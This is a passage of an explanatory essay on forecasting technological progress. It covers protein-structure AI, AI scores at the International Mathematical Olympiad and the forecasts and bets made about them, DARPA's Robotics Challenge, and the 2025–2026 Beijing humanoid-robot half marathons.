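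Outeiral's own essay contains some of the evidence against his thesis. IsoDDE roughly doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases, according to its developer. Designers of new proteins use AlphaFold to discard designs that won't fold, and their success rates rose about tenfold within months. Antibodies are the hardest example to reconcile with his thesis, because evolutionary correlations give almost no help with them. The first antibodies designed by generative AI, in 2023, were disappointing, but about two years later four companies reported success rates ranging from several percent to a little over ten percent. Outeiral answers that designers fix most of an antibody's structure in advance and leave the model only a few loops to predict. That is plausible, but it also means that the approach can go further without evolutionary data than his main argument suggests.

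Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Progress on single proteins had to slow, because a median score of 92.4 leaves little room to improve before experimental error hides any further gains. On complexes, the gain between 2020 and 2022 was as abrupt as any before it. The evidence on drugs is mixed, and outsiders can't tell how much of IsoDDE's improvement comes from better methods and how much from private data. Outeiral sees no real progress on moving structures, which he blames partly on the lack of good tests with reliable reference data. Without such tests, a forecaster has no underlying measure to follow and would struggle to tell a plateau from the early part of a rise.

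## Mathematics contests and the forecasts made before them

People who doubted the desert vehicles or the protein models seldom gave probabilities. In mathematics, several groups published probabilities years before AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, so their forecasts can be scored.

The IMO is a yearly contest for pre-university students. Contestants write proofs for six problems, three in each of two sessions of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and roughly one contestant in ten wins gold. Problems 3 and 6, the last in each session, are usually the hardest.

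Two public challenges call for an AI to win gold. The IMO Grand Challenge, which AI researchers launched in 2019, requires the AI to work within the contest's time limits and its makers to release it publicly before the first day. The AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, which the trading firm XTX Markets announced in 2023, offers $5 million for a publicly shared model that wins gold.

A gold medal is a pass-or-fail result based on an underlying points score. Suppose gold takes five complete solutions out of six, and a system has the same independent chance of solving each problem. At 40% per problem it wins gold 4% of the time, and at 80% it wins 66% of the time. Real problems differ a lot in difficulty, so these figures are only a guide.

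### The contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. The 60 to 70 participants gave probability distributions for the best AI score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The prize money came to about $80 per person for each benchmark.

MATH, a set of contest problems with short answers, was the hardest of the four for AI. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt, whose group had created the dataset, found the 2025 forecast surprisingly high. At least one person had told the group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

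| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, up to professional level) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MATH, the best AI score nearly reached the level forecast for 2025, three years early. The jump came from Minerva, a language model that Google published on the day the forecasts came due. If they had come due one day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same MATH forecast would have been too high. A single deadline is therefore a poor test of a forecast when scores rise in steps this large.

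Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters hadn't tried hard enough. The payouts were small, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range people could enter. But he had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, for a MATH forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50% by 2026.

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the second year. He reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) that the best scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Both were well within the range he had expected, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again made forecasts for MMLU that were far too low, although they had an extra month of information and could read his published forecast.

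He had reached his MATH forecast partly by listing specific improvements someone might make, such as more training on mathematics and better ways of combining several answers, and guessing how many points each would add. His guesses totaled about 14 points. He later put the actual gain at 18 points and found that most of the sources he had listed contributed, though he had forgotten that larger models usually also get more training data.

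### Superforecasters and specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute included the same two benchmarks in a much broader tournament in 2022, with questions on AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. It compared specialists in each field with "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on earlier questions. Participants made a first forecast, tried to persuade each other where they disagreed, and then forecast again. The median dates of the two stages were July and October.

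In the first stage, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55%. A year later the best score was 69.6%. They had failed to anticipate Minerva, which came out about when the first forecasts were due. The AI specialists gave higher figures from the start, possibly because more of them had already heard of Minerva. By the final stage, the specialists' median for 2024 was 80%, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress.

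The tournament's questions covered 2024 and 2030, so in August 2023 Steinhardt could only score it provisionally, using newer Metaculus forecasts in place of the 2024 results. If a forecaster's distribution is right, results should exceed its 95th percentile 5% of the time. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU result would. The chances of exceeding the specialists' 95th percentiles were 15% and 30%. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the specialists, the superforecasters and Hypermind. The ranking rests on only two benchmarks and includes Steinhardt's own forecasts, but every group that missed badly had forecast scores that were too low.

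### The odds on a gold medal

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, argued online about how AI progress happens. Christiano expects it to be mostly continuous. He thinks that before one system does something very well, another usually does it fairly well, and that when many people are investing in a field, few single insights are left that would bring large gains. Yudkowsky expects some of the most important advances to be jumps that trend lines miss. He thought olympiad gold might need a trick comparable to the one behind the Go program AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, though he said someone might already have published such a trick.

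Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by a run of shocking theorem-proving results in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. Another participant mentioned that Metaculus put the chance of an AI meeting the Grand Challenge by 2025 at about 8%, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky replied that his own probability was at least 16%.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) set out a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to win gold under the Grand Challenge's time limits. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16%. Christiano had begun at under 4%, then doubled his figure after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs. He gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years, and perhaps 20% to one winning bronze or silver. The two staked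 what Christiano called epistemic credit rather than money.

His reasons for moving up were mostly about luck. An AI would get four attempts, four solutions are enough for gold in some years, and some problems can be solved by long mechanical calculation, which is easy for a computer. A reader who had served on the jury of another olympiad, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, went further, arguing that a program could have scored 35 points in 2015 with special methods for geometry and equations and hardly any general ability.

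Other people were more optimistic than either of them. In early 2022, one trader on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, pushed the market's probability of an AI gold by 2025 down from 58% to 40%. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a wager against Michael Vassar that dropped the requirement to publish the AI.

### From 28 points to 42

| Year | System | Points | Gold cutoff | Time | Graded by |
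|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | 29 | up to three days | two mathematicians, by IMO rules |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | 35 | contest time | IMO |
| 2025 | experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | 35 | contest time | former medallists |
| 2026 | Nemotron system (NVIDIA) | 30 | 29 | contest time | IMO |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 | 29 | fixed limit | IMO |
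| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 | 29 | fixed limit | IMO |

The 2024 system missed gold by one point. It solved four of the six problems, including problem 6, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. The two it missed were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that people first translated the problems into a formal language. The system solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for the others.

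In 2025 Google and OpenAI announced within days of each other that their models had scored 35 points, each with five complete solutions. Google had its answers officially graded. OpenAI did not enter the contest, but gave its model the problems in two sessions of four and a half hours without internet or other tools, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs. GDN Online reported that this was the first year the contest officially coordinated with AI developers.

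A year later, in Shanghai, dots-note-3.0 scored the full 42 marks. The model was made by the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), and Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes it as the lightest in its family. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The same article reports that an investor, Deedy Das, gave the problems to four other AI models and that all four scored 42.

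### Formal proofs, then ordinary language

AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A language model suggested steps, and a search method from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, explored the combinations. Whenever the search found a proof that Lean accepted, the team used it to train the model further, which let the system attempt harder problems. This training needs many problems, and few existed in formal language, so another model translated about a million from ordinary mathematical writing. During the contest, AlphaProof generated variations of the contest problems and kept training on them.

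AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that works out the consequences of a geometric diagram. When the program could not find a proof, the model proposed an extra point or line. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 83% of the IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for its predecessor. It solved the 2024 geometry problem in 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language.

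The 2025 systems were general reasoning models that read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) explains that Gemini explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them. Google had trained it on problems that take many steps of reasoning, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Google also gave the model a collection of good solutions and some general hints on IMO problems. The IMO confirmed that the answers were correct but did not examine how the system had produced them.

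A system that doesn't use Lean needs another way to tell good proofs from bad ones. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes in full how NVIDIA's system did this. For each problem, three versions of a model wrote 384 candidate proofs. Two of the versions then graded each proof eight times apiece, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 grades were perfect. If none passed, the models revised the best 16 proofs using the graders' criticisms and tried again, for up to eight rounds. A final panel chose among the remaining proofs.

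The checkers overestimated the score because they credited proofs of problems 3 and 6 that earned one point each. They put the total at about 32 points, while the official graders gave 30. Given more time, the system produced a better answer to problem 6 after almost eight and a half hours, which independent mathematicians later graded at 4 out of 7.

The time limit doesn't put people and machines on equal terms. NVIDIA's system used about 4,800 hours of processor time, equivalent to running about 530 of its chips for the full nine hours of the contest. A human contestant has the same nine hours but can't write hundreds of proofs at once. In 2026 the AI companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and Xiaohongshu said the rules banned human intervention during testing.

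The test setup, meaning the software, instructions, tools and budget around a model, can also determine which medal it wins. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares models on the 2026 problems in two agent programs, with no credit given for incomplete proofs. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its maker's program and 32.0 in AutoFyn, which took it past the gold cutoff without any change to the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2 points, and Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both. Someone forecasting when an AI will win gold therefore also has to predict what people will build around the models.

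### How much one event reveals

Christiano has confirmed that the 2025 results settled the bet in Yudkowsky's favour. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. For an event that happened:

- a 5% forecast scores (1 − 0.05)² = 0.9025
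- a 20% forecast scores (1 − 0.20)² = 0.64

If the event had not happened, the 5% forecast would have scored 0.0025 and the 20% forecast 0.04, so the first would have looked better. By the same rule, Christiano's 8% scores 0.85 and Yudkowsky's 16% scores 0.71. Both did worse than a 50% forecast, which always scores 0.25. The Manifold market, at 40% in early 2022, scores 0.36. The Metaculus forecast of 8% is harder to score because the Grand Challenge required public release and neither 2025 model was public.

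These scores are weak evidence of who forecasts better. Events that a perfect forecaster puts at 5% still happen one time in twenty. The gold medal was four times as likely on a 20% forecast as on a 5% one. An observer who trusted the two forecasts equally beforehand, and assumed that one of them was right, should therefore favor the 20% forecast by 4 to 1. If 20% is correct, reaching 20 to 1 would take about 21 independent questions with the same pair of forecasts, on average. With forecasts of 8% and 16%, and 16% correct, it would take about 87. Questions about AI in the same few years are also not independent, since one general advance can settle many of them at once.

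Christiano offered Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit" if an AI won gold, which means doubling the weight given to Yudkowsky's views relative to Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit.

He had been more confident that an AI would not solve the hardest problem, giving it a 4% chance, and he was right. His rule was to count problem 6 as the hardest, or problem 3 if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. In 2025 neither company's model solved problem 6. An AI that could solve every problem arrived a year after the bet ended.

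### What the gold medal was supposed to show

Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly, from 25% to about 40%. It would also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from modest to overwhelming ability, from 30% to 50%. He added that a loss would suggest his error bars were too narrow.

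Each of these changes multiplies the odds by about two. They look large because he thought a gold medal was so unlikely. To be consistent, he should have lowered his 25% only to about 24% after four contests without a gold medal.

But Christiano did not think the bet tested the main disagreement. He wrote that theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and little past investment, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. Yudkowsky had anticipated this kind of response. When another participant in the 2021 discussion asked whether a gold medal would count against Christiano's view, Yudkowsky answered that he could imagine Christiano attributing it afterwards to much larger models. By their own accounts, then, both men could keep their views whichever way the bet came out.

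The record since 2024 fits Christiano's picture better than the lost bet suggests. The best scores in three successive contests were 28, 35 and 42, a gain of one problem each year. The silver medal gave a year's warning of the gold, and after the silver the Manifold price stood at 69%. Progress was less even than the scores suggest, because between 2024 and 2025 the time taken also fell from days to hours and the translators became unnecessary. Yudkowsky's side of the argument holds up better over the longer period. In 2021 nobody had a graph that pointed to gold in 2025, and his guess of major results by 2024 was only slightly early.

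Later events have mostly supported Christiano's first inference, that a gold medal would mean powerful AI was closer. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved several conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős, though *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* classes these as low-hanging fruit, and one turned out to be a problem from a 2012 Chinese team selection test. By autumn AI was solving much harder problems. FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, includes 49 that were unsolved when mathematicians posed them. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) counts ten of them as solved, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI. Graders had classed one of the ten in advance as a breakthrough. The olympiad offers little evidence, however, on whether takeoff will be hard.

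### Trend, effort or method

On MATH, the forecasters projected slow growth from a very low starting score. They had little other evidence, because people had tried only a few models on the dataset. Minerva, a larger model with extra training on mathematical text, wrote out its reasoning and took a majority vote among many answers. Both techniques became common only after the 2021 forecasts. Although the forecasters could not have known which technique would work, they could have known that few people had tried anything yet. A reader of Steinhardt's first review pointed out that on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's introduction. That precedent would have justified a much wider range, even without a higher central forecast.

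For the olympiad, effort and method are harder to separate. The silver medal depended on the AlphaZero search, which descends directly from the AlphaGo trick that Yudkowsky had in mind. That search had been public since 2017, but a large company applied it to millions of problems only after 2021. Spending has kept growing, and NVIDIA trained one of its two specialist olympiad models on more than a thousand of its most powerful chips.

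The gold medal came from a different method, so a forecaster who projected AlphaProof's progress would have got the date right partly for the wrong reason. But more than one team had this method, unlike AlphaFold 2's in 2020. Two companies reached the same score at the same contest. Moshkov and colleagues also cite Huang and Yang, who reached gold level on the 2025 problems by having publicly available models check and revise their own proofs. General reasoning models had improved across the field, which a secret trick is unlikely to explain.

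This suggests that forecasters were watching the wrong measure. The Grand Challenge was about formal proofs, where Christiano rightly saw no trend. MATH tested general language models that answered in ordinary language, and scores on it rose from 7% to 70% between 2021 and 2023. Some people noticed this progress, and after Minerva the Metaculus forecast for olympiad gold moved from about ten years away to about seven, when it was actually three years away. MATH requires only short answers, so a careful forecaster in 2022 still had reason to doubt that models would soon write complete proofs.

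### Forecasts made since 2025

Forecasters have done better on more recent questions. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and its newsletter, to predict where several measures of AI progress would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

| Measure | Earlier value | Median forecast | Result |
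|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with OpenAI's o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

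Four of the five benchmark results were above the median forecast, though two of them only barely. The largest benchmark error was 20 points, on Cybench, about half the error on MATH in 2022. The forecasters were too optimistic about software. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The respondents were unusually optimistic, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so their forecasts don't show that forecasters in general have learned to expect fast progress. Even this group underestimated revenue by almost half. It also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, about the same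 as for answering 50% every time.

The survey's 2026 edition can't be scored until the year ends, but a simple backtest on FrontierMath suggests that forecasts based on past gains are still too low. Scores rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, and assuming an equal gain the next year gives a forecast of about 79% for December 2026, or about 57% if the 2025 gain is measured from o3's 24%. By autumn, *Calabi-Yau at 50* put AI's success rate on well-defined research problems at 90%, citing scores on the benchmark's hardest tier, which should have lagged behind the rest.

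## Humanoid robots from the 2013 trials to the 2026 half marathon

A robot can fall after one bad step, whereas an AI model can check and rewrite a proof before anyone grades it. Humanoid robots fell repeatedly in front of an audience at DARPA's Robotics Challenge, which ended in June 2015, but in April 2026 a humanoid ran a half marathon in Beijing faster than any person ever has.

### The trials of 2013

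In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan. Radiation made it dangerous for people to assess the damage, and the robots sent in instead were largely ineffective (Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma, *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, 2018). In response, DARPA launched the Robotics Challenge in 2012. The agency wanted robots that could use doors, ladders, tools and vehicles made for people, while a human operator supervised from a distance over a poor radio link.

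Sixteen teams took part in trials at a Florida speedway in December 2013. The eight tasks were driving a utility vehicle and getting out of it, crossing rough ground, climbing an industrial ladder, clearing debris from a doorway, opening several doors, cutting through a wall, closing valves, and connecting a fire hose. Teams attempted the tasks separately and had 30 minutes for each. Each task was worth up to three points, plus one for doing it without human intervention, so the maximum total was 32.

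SCHAFT, a Japanese company that Google had just bought, won the 2013 DARPA trials with 27 points. The other teams scored from 20 down to 3, except for three that scored zero (Hetherington, 2013, *DARPA Trials 2013*). One of the three was NASA's Johnson Space Center, which had built its robot, Valkyrie, more or less from scratch.

Gill Pratt, who ran the programme, said at the start that he would be thrilled if even one team scored half the points. Four did, according to DARPA (2013). Pratt had good information but chose to be cautious. In Ackerman's *DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials* (2013), he explains that DARPA had visited the teams it funded, watched their software in a simulated contest, and set the difficulty of the tasks accordingly. DARPA also left enough range in the scoring that no team would get every point. The lack of a perfect score in 2013 was therefore partly a design choice,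 and is weaker evidence about the state of robotics than the lack of a finisher in the Mojave.

### The finals of 2015

The finals took place at a fairground in Pomona, California, and joined the tasks into one course. A robot drove a vehicle past barriers, got out, opened a door and went through it, turned a valve, and cut a hole in a sheet of drywall. It then did a surprise task, pulling a lever on the first day and moving a plug to another socket on the second. Finally, it crossed rubble and climbed four steps. Each task was worth one point, with no partial credit. Each team had two runs of up to an hour each, and the better one counted.

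| | Trials, December 2013 | Finals, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 16 | 23 |
| Teams with zero points | 3 | 4 |
| Median score | 27% of the maximum | 50% |
| Teams with at least half the points | 4 | 12 |
| Teams with full marks | 0 | 3 |
| Time allowed | 30 minutes for each task | 60 minutes for all eight |
| Attempts | one | better of two |
| Safety line to catch a falling robot | yes | no |

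Team KAIST from South Korea completed all eight tasks in 44 minutes 28 seconds and won $2 million. IHMC Robotics, from a Florida research institute, took 50:26, and Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue took 55:15. In informal tests, a non-athlete finished the course in about two minutes.

The robots fell 26 times in the official runs. Only Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP, got up without human help and carried on. Falls had been less visible in 2013 because, as *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at Darpa Robotics Challenge* points out, tethers caught the robots. Videos of the falls shaped the public's view of the finals, even though three teams had completed every task DARPA set. One compilation had 1.4 million views within a month.

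### How much of the gain was real

Several rule changes made the finals harder. DARPA (2014) announced that robots would run without power cords, safety lines or communication cables, and would get about a quarter of the total time they had in Florida. It also said that nobody could touch a robot that fell or got stuck. DARPA later relaxed the last rule, and in Pomona a team could pick up its robot and put it back on the course, but lost at least ten minutes by doing so.

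Other changes made the finals easier. DARPA replaced the ladder with four steps and a handrail, and dropped the fire hose task. Its original 2012 plan had been harder still, requiring robots to break through a concrete panel and replace a cooling pump. Sofge (2015), in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, criticised the agency for easing the tasks. Teams could also avoid some of the difficulty in the rubble task, which offered a choice between tilted concrete blocks and loose debris. Robots on wheels or tracks could push through the debris.

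The scores from individual tasks help to separate progress from rule changes. In 2013, SCHAFT earned full marks on six of the eight tasks, IHMC on four, Tartan Rescue on three and KAIST on one. In 2015, IHMC, Tartan Rescue and KAIST each completed all eight. Full marks in 2013 required a run without human intervention, so the laxer standard in 2015 explains part of KAIST's rise from one to eight, but hardly all of it. Driving is the clearest case of real improvement. SCHAFT got one point out of four for the vehicle task in 2013, while at least five teams drove the vehicle and got out of it in 2015.

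SCHAFT could have given a better idea of how fast the best robots were improving, but it withdrew in 2014 to develop a commercial product. The six tasks it completed in Florida had already shown publicly that the best robots were close to a perfect score, eighteen months before any robot achieved one.

The improvement also went mostly to teams with experience:

| Team | 2013 (points out of 32) | 2015 (tasks out of 8) |
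|---|---|---|
| KAIST | 8 | 8 |
| IHMC Robotics | 20 | 8 |
| Tartan Rescue | 18 | 8 |
| MIT | 16 | 7 |
| RoboSimian (NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory) | 14 | 7 |
| WPI-CMU | 11 | 7 |
| TRACLabs | 11 | 5 |
| Trooper (Lockheed Martin) | 9 | 2 |
| THOR | 8 | 3 |
| ViGIR | 8 | 3 |
| HKU | 3 | 0 |

Judging by name and affiliation, 13 of the 23 teams in Pomona had competed in the 2013 trials. They completed an average of 4.9 tasks, compared with 2.9 for the newcomers. Money helped some of them. DARPA funded most of the finalists, and it also oversaw and paid for Atlas, the humanoid that IHMC, MIT and several other teams used. The manufacturer, Boston Dynamics, rebuilt three quarters of Atlas before the finals.

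The robots also varied widely in ability. If each had had an independent 50% chance on every task, the expected number of perfect scores would have been about 0.1, but there were three. Chance mattered too, because each team had only two runs. In its own account of the finals (included in Spenko and colleagues), DARPA concedes that ten or more runs per team would have given a more reliable ranking.

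In January 2015 DARPA forecast in *Upgraded Atlas Robot to Go Wireless as the Stakes Are Raised* that the top teams would complete every task. Regular reviews had shown the teams working at a much higher level than the year before. The forecast proved correct at the finals five months later. As in the desert races, the organisers saw the improvement before the public did.

### What the operators did

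The operators worked out of sight of the course and knew only what the robot's sensors sent them. During the "indoor" tasks, from the valve to the rubble, DARPA's equipment let images through in one-second bursts separated by blackouts of up to 30 seconds. A slow link of 9,600 bits per second stayed open throughout. DARPA used the blackouts to give a time advantage to robots that could act on their own. It shortened them during the run and ended them after about 45 minutes so that weaker teams could eventually score as well, but KAIST had finished by then.

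All the robots were partly autonomous. An operator typically marked the valve or the drill in an image, and the robot's software refined the position, planned the arm movement and kept the robot balanced. The operator could correct a planned footstep before the robot took it. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that most teams prepared a single plan for each task because they knew in advance what kind of door handle, valve and vehicle to expect. The robots that turned the valve in Pomona therefore had no general ability to turn valves.

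### The teams' own accounts of their failures

Atkeson and his co-authors, members of the Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon team (WPI-CMU), asked the other teams what had gone wrong. The answers showed that all of the top six teams had major operator errors that caused a fall, a long delay or a failed task. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), from the German team that came fourth, describes a second run in which an operator triggered the wrong motion. The robot also got tangled in debris, a situation the crew had never practised, and its motors overheated while they tried to free it.

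Small differences from the practice course also caused trouble. KAIST had problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had trained with. A Japanese team, AIST-NEDO, misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres, and its robot fell as it came off the rough terrain. IHMC's robot fell on the stairs partly because of a software bug that extensive testing had missed.

Some equipment was also unreliable. WPI-CMU's Atlas ran for hours, or at most days, between failures, and its forearm motors shut down when they overheated. Atkeson and colleagues note that the winners in both years, SCHAFT and KAIST, had put a lot of effort into managing heat. KAIST blew air over the main leg motors, which let them carry 1.7 times their rated continuous current. This produced about 1.7 times the turning force, which is roughly proportional to current, and 2.9 times the heat in the windings, which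 grows with the square of the current. Without the cooling, the motors would soon have had to stop.

KAIST had also learned in Florida that wheels worked better than legs on a flat floor. Its robot knelt and rolled on wheels at its knees, and stood only to climb. CHIMP moved on tracks. Of the three robots with perfect scores, only IHMC's relied on two legs for the whole course.

*NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, reports that WPI-CMU was the only team to try every task without a fall or a human rescue. Its software used the robot's motion and the forces on it to estimate whether it was about to tip over. When the estimate left a safe region, the robot froze and the operator fixed the problem. This prevented a fall when the robot nearly pushed itself over with the drill. The team also chose not to hurry, and its first run ended about 30 seconds before the time limit.

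### Why few useful humanoids followed

The fall rate alone ruled out most jobs. The robots fell 26 times in 46 runs of at most an hour each, an average of at least once every 1.8 hours. At that rate, a robot would have about a 1% chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without falling. Somebody would usually have to go and pick it up after a fall, which nobody could do in a contaminated reactor building. The robots were also about twenty times slower than a person and needed operators who had practised for months.

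Humanoids showed the same weakness in later tests. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) describes trials in which Valkyrie was to help deal with improvised bombs. Of 33 timed runs, 19 succeeded, ten ended in a fall and four in a stance from which the robot could not continue walking. Several falls happened because it stubbed a toe on a concrete block or misread the force on its feet. *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing* (2023), an account of a contest for remotely operated robots, reports that humanoids still fell and could not recover without human help. SCHAFT never brought its product to market, and Google's parent company closed the firm in 2018.

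The damage a fall could do also slowed learning, because engineers who can't let a robot fall have trouble teaching it to stay upright. At the rehearsal in Pomona, IHMC and WPI-CMU skipped most of the tasks because safety lines were not allowed and they feared a fall would wreck their robots. Few teams had a spare. DARPA had agreed to pay Boston Dynamics about $10.9 million for seven of the first Atlas robots, or roughly $1.6 million each including development. WPI-CMU's Atlas ran on 480 volts, so nobody could touch it without rubber gloves.

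The finals changed the research agenda. DARPA attributes the robots' slowness partly to control methods that kept them statically stable, with their weight always above their feet, so that they could stop at any moment without toppling. A running robot can't stay statically stable, because it spends part of every stride in the air. Atkeson and colleagues argued that, if the sensors and software can keep up, dynamic motion is often easier than careful stepping, much as a bicycle is easier to ride at speed.

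### The Beijing half marathons

Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the south-east of the city, held the first half marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025, on a course beside the one for human runners. Six of the 21 robots finished the 21.1 kilometres. Many fell, and some had their heads come off. The winner, Tiangong Ultra from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds.

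People helped the robots a great deal. Yang and Li (2026) recall in *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon* that engineers carried computers as they ran after their robots. Tiangong Ultra followed a guide who ran ahead with a signalling device, and its team changed the battery three times. The rules also let a team replace a broken robot with another, for a time penalty.

More than 100 teams entered the half marathon of 19 April 2026, and 47 reportedly finished. About 40% of the robots steered themselves, and people steered the rest by remote control. Both kinds competed for the same title, but officials multiplied a remote-controlled robot's time by 1.2, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). The robots started 30 seconds apart. A judge in a golf cart followed each one and recorded battery changes, rule violations and time penalties. Mats along the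 route timed each robot by reading a chip on it.

The fastest robot to cover the course was remote-controlled and took 48:19. The multiplier raised its time to 57:59, which put it behind three autonomous robots that finished in about 50, 51 and 53 minutes. All four came from Honor, a Chinese smartphone maker. The champion, called Lightning or Flash in English-language reports, took 50:26. Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human world record of 57:20 in Lisbon a month earlier.

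The champion also needed help from people, who got it back on its feet after it crashed into a barricade and fell on the last stretch, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). Such help would normally disqualify a human runner. It does not change the comparison of speeds, because the robot lost time by falling and still won by almost seven minutes. But it shows that the fastest humanoid in the world could not be relied on to run 21 kilometres unaided.

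The winning time fell by a factor of 3.2 in a year, while the share of robots that finished rose from 29% to at most 47%. By the formula for the desert races, the mean distance between race-ending failures rose from about 17 kilometres to at most 28, less than one doubling. The 2026 course was harder, with more slopes and curves, and the much larger field probably included more beginners, so this comparison understates the engineering progress. Even so, the jump was mainly in the speed of the best robots.

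A trend line would not have predicted that jump. In 2021 Cassie, a pair of robotic legs from Oregon State University, ran 5 kilometres outdoors in 53 minutes. Tiangong Ultra's average speed in the 2025 half marathon was about 40% higher, at 8 kilometres an hour. If speeds had kept improving at that rate, the winning time in 2026 would have been about 2 hours 27 minutes. The actual winner averaged 25 kilometres an hour and finished in just over a third of that time. One warning came in August 2025, when a robot from the Chinese company Unitree won a 1,500-metre race in Beijing at almost 14 kilometres an hour. Its speed suggested that the first half marathon had understated how fast humanoids could already run.

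### What made the robots faster

Honor engineer Du Xiaodi attributed the result to hardware. In the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026), he said the team modelled the robot on outstanding human athletes, with legs about 95 centimetres long, and gave it a powerful liquid-cooling system developed largely in-house.

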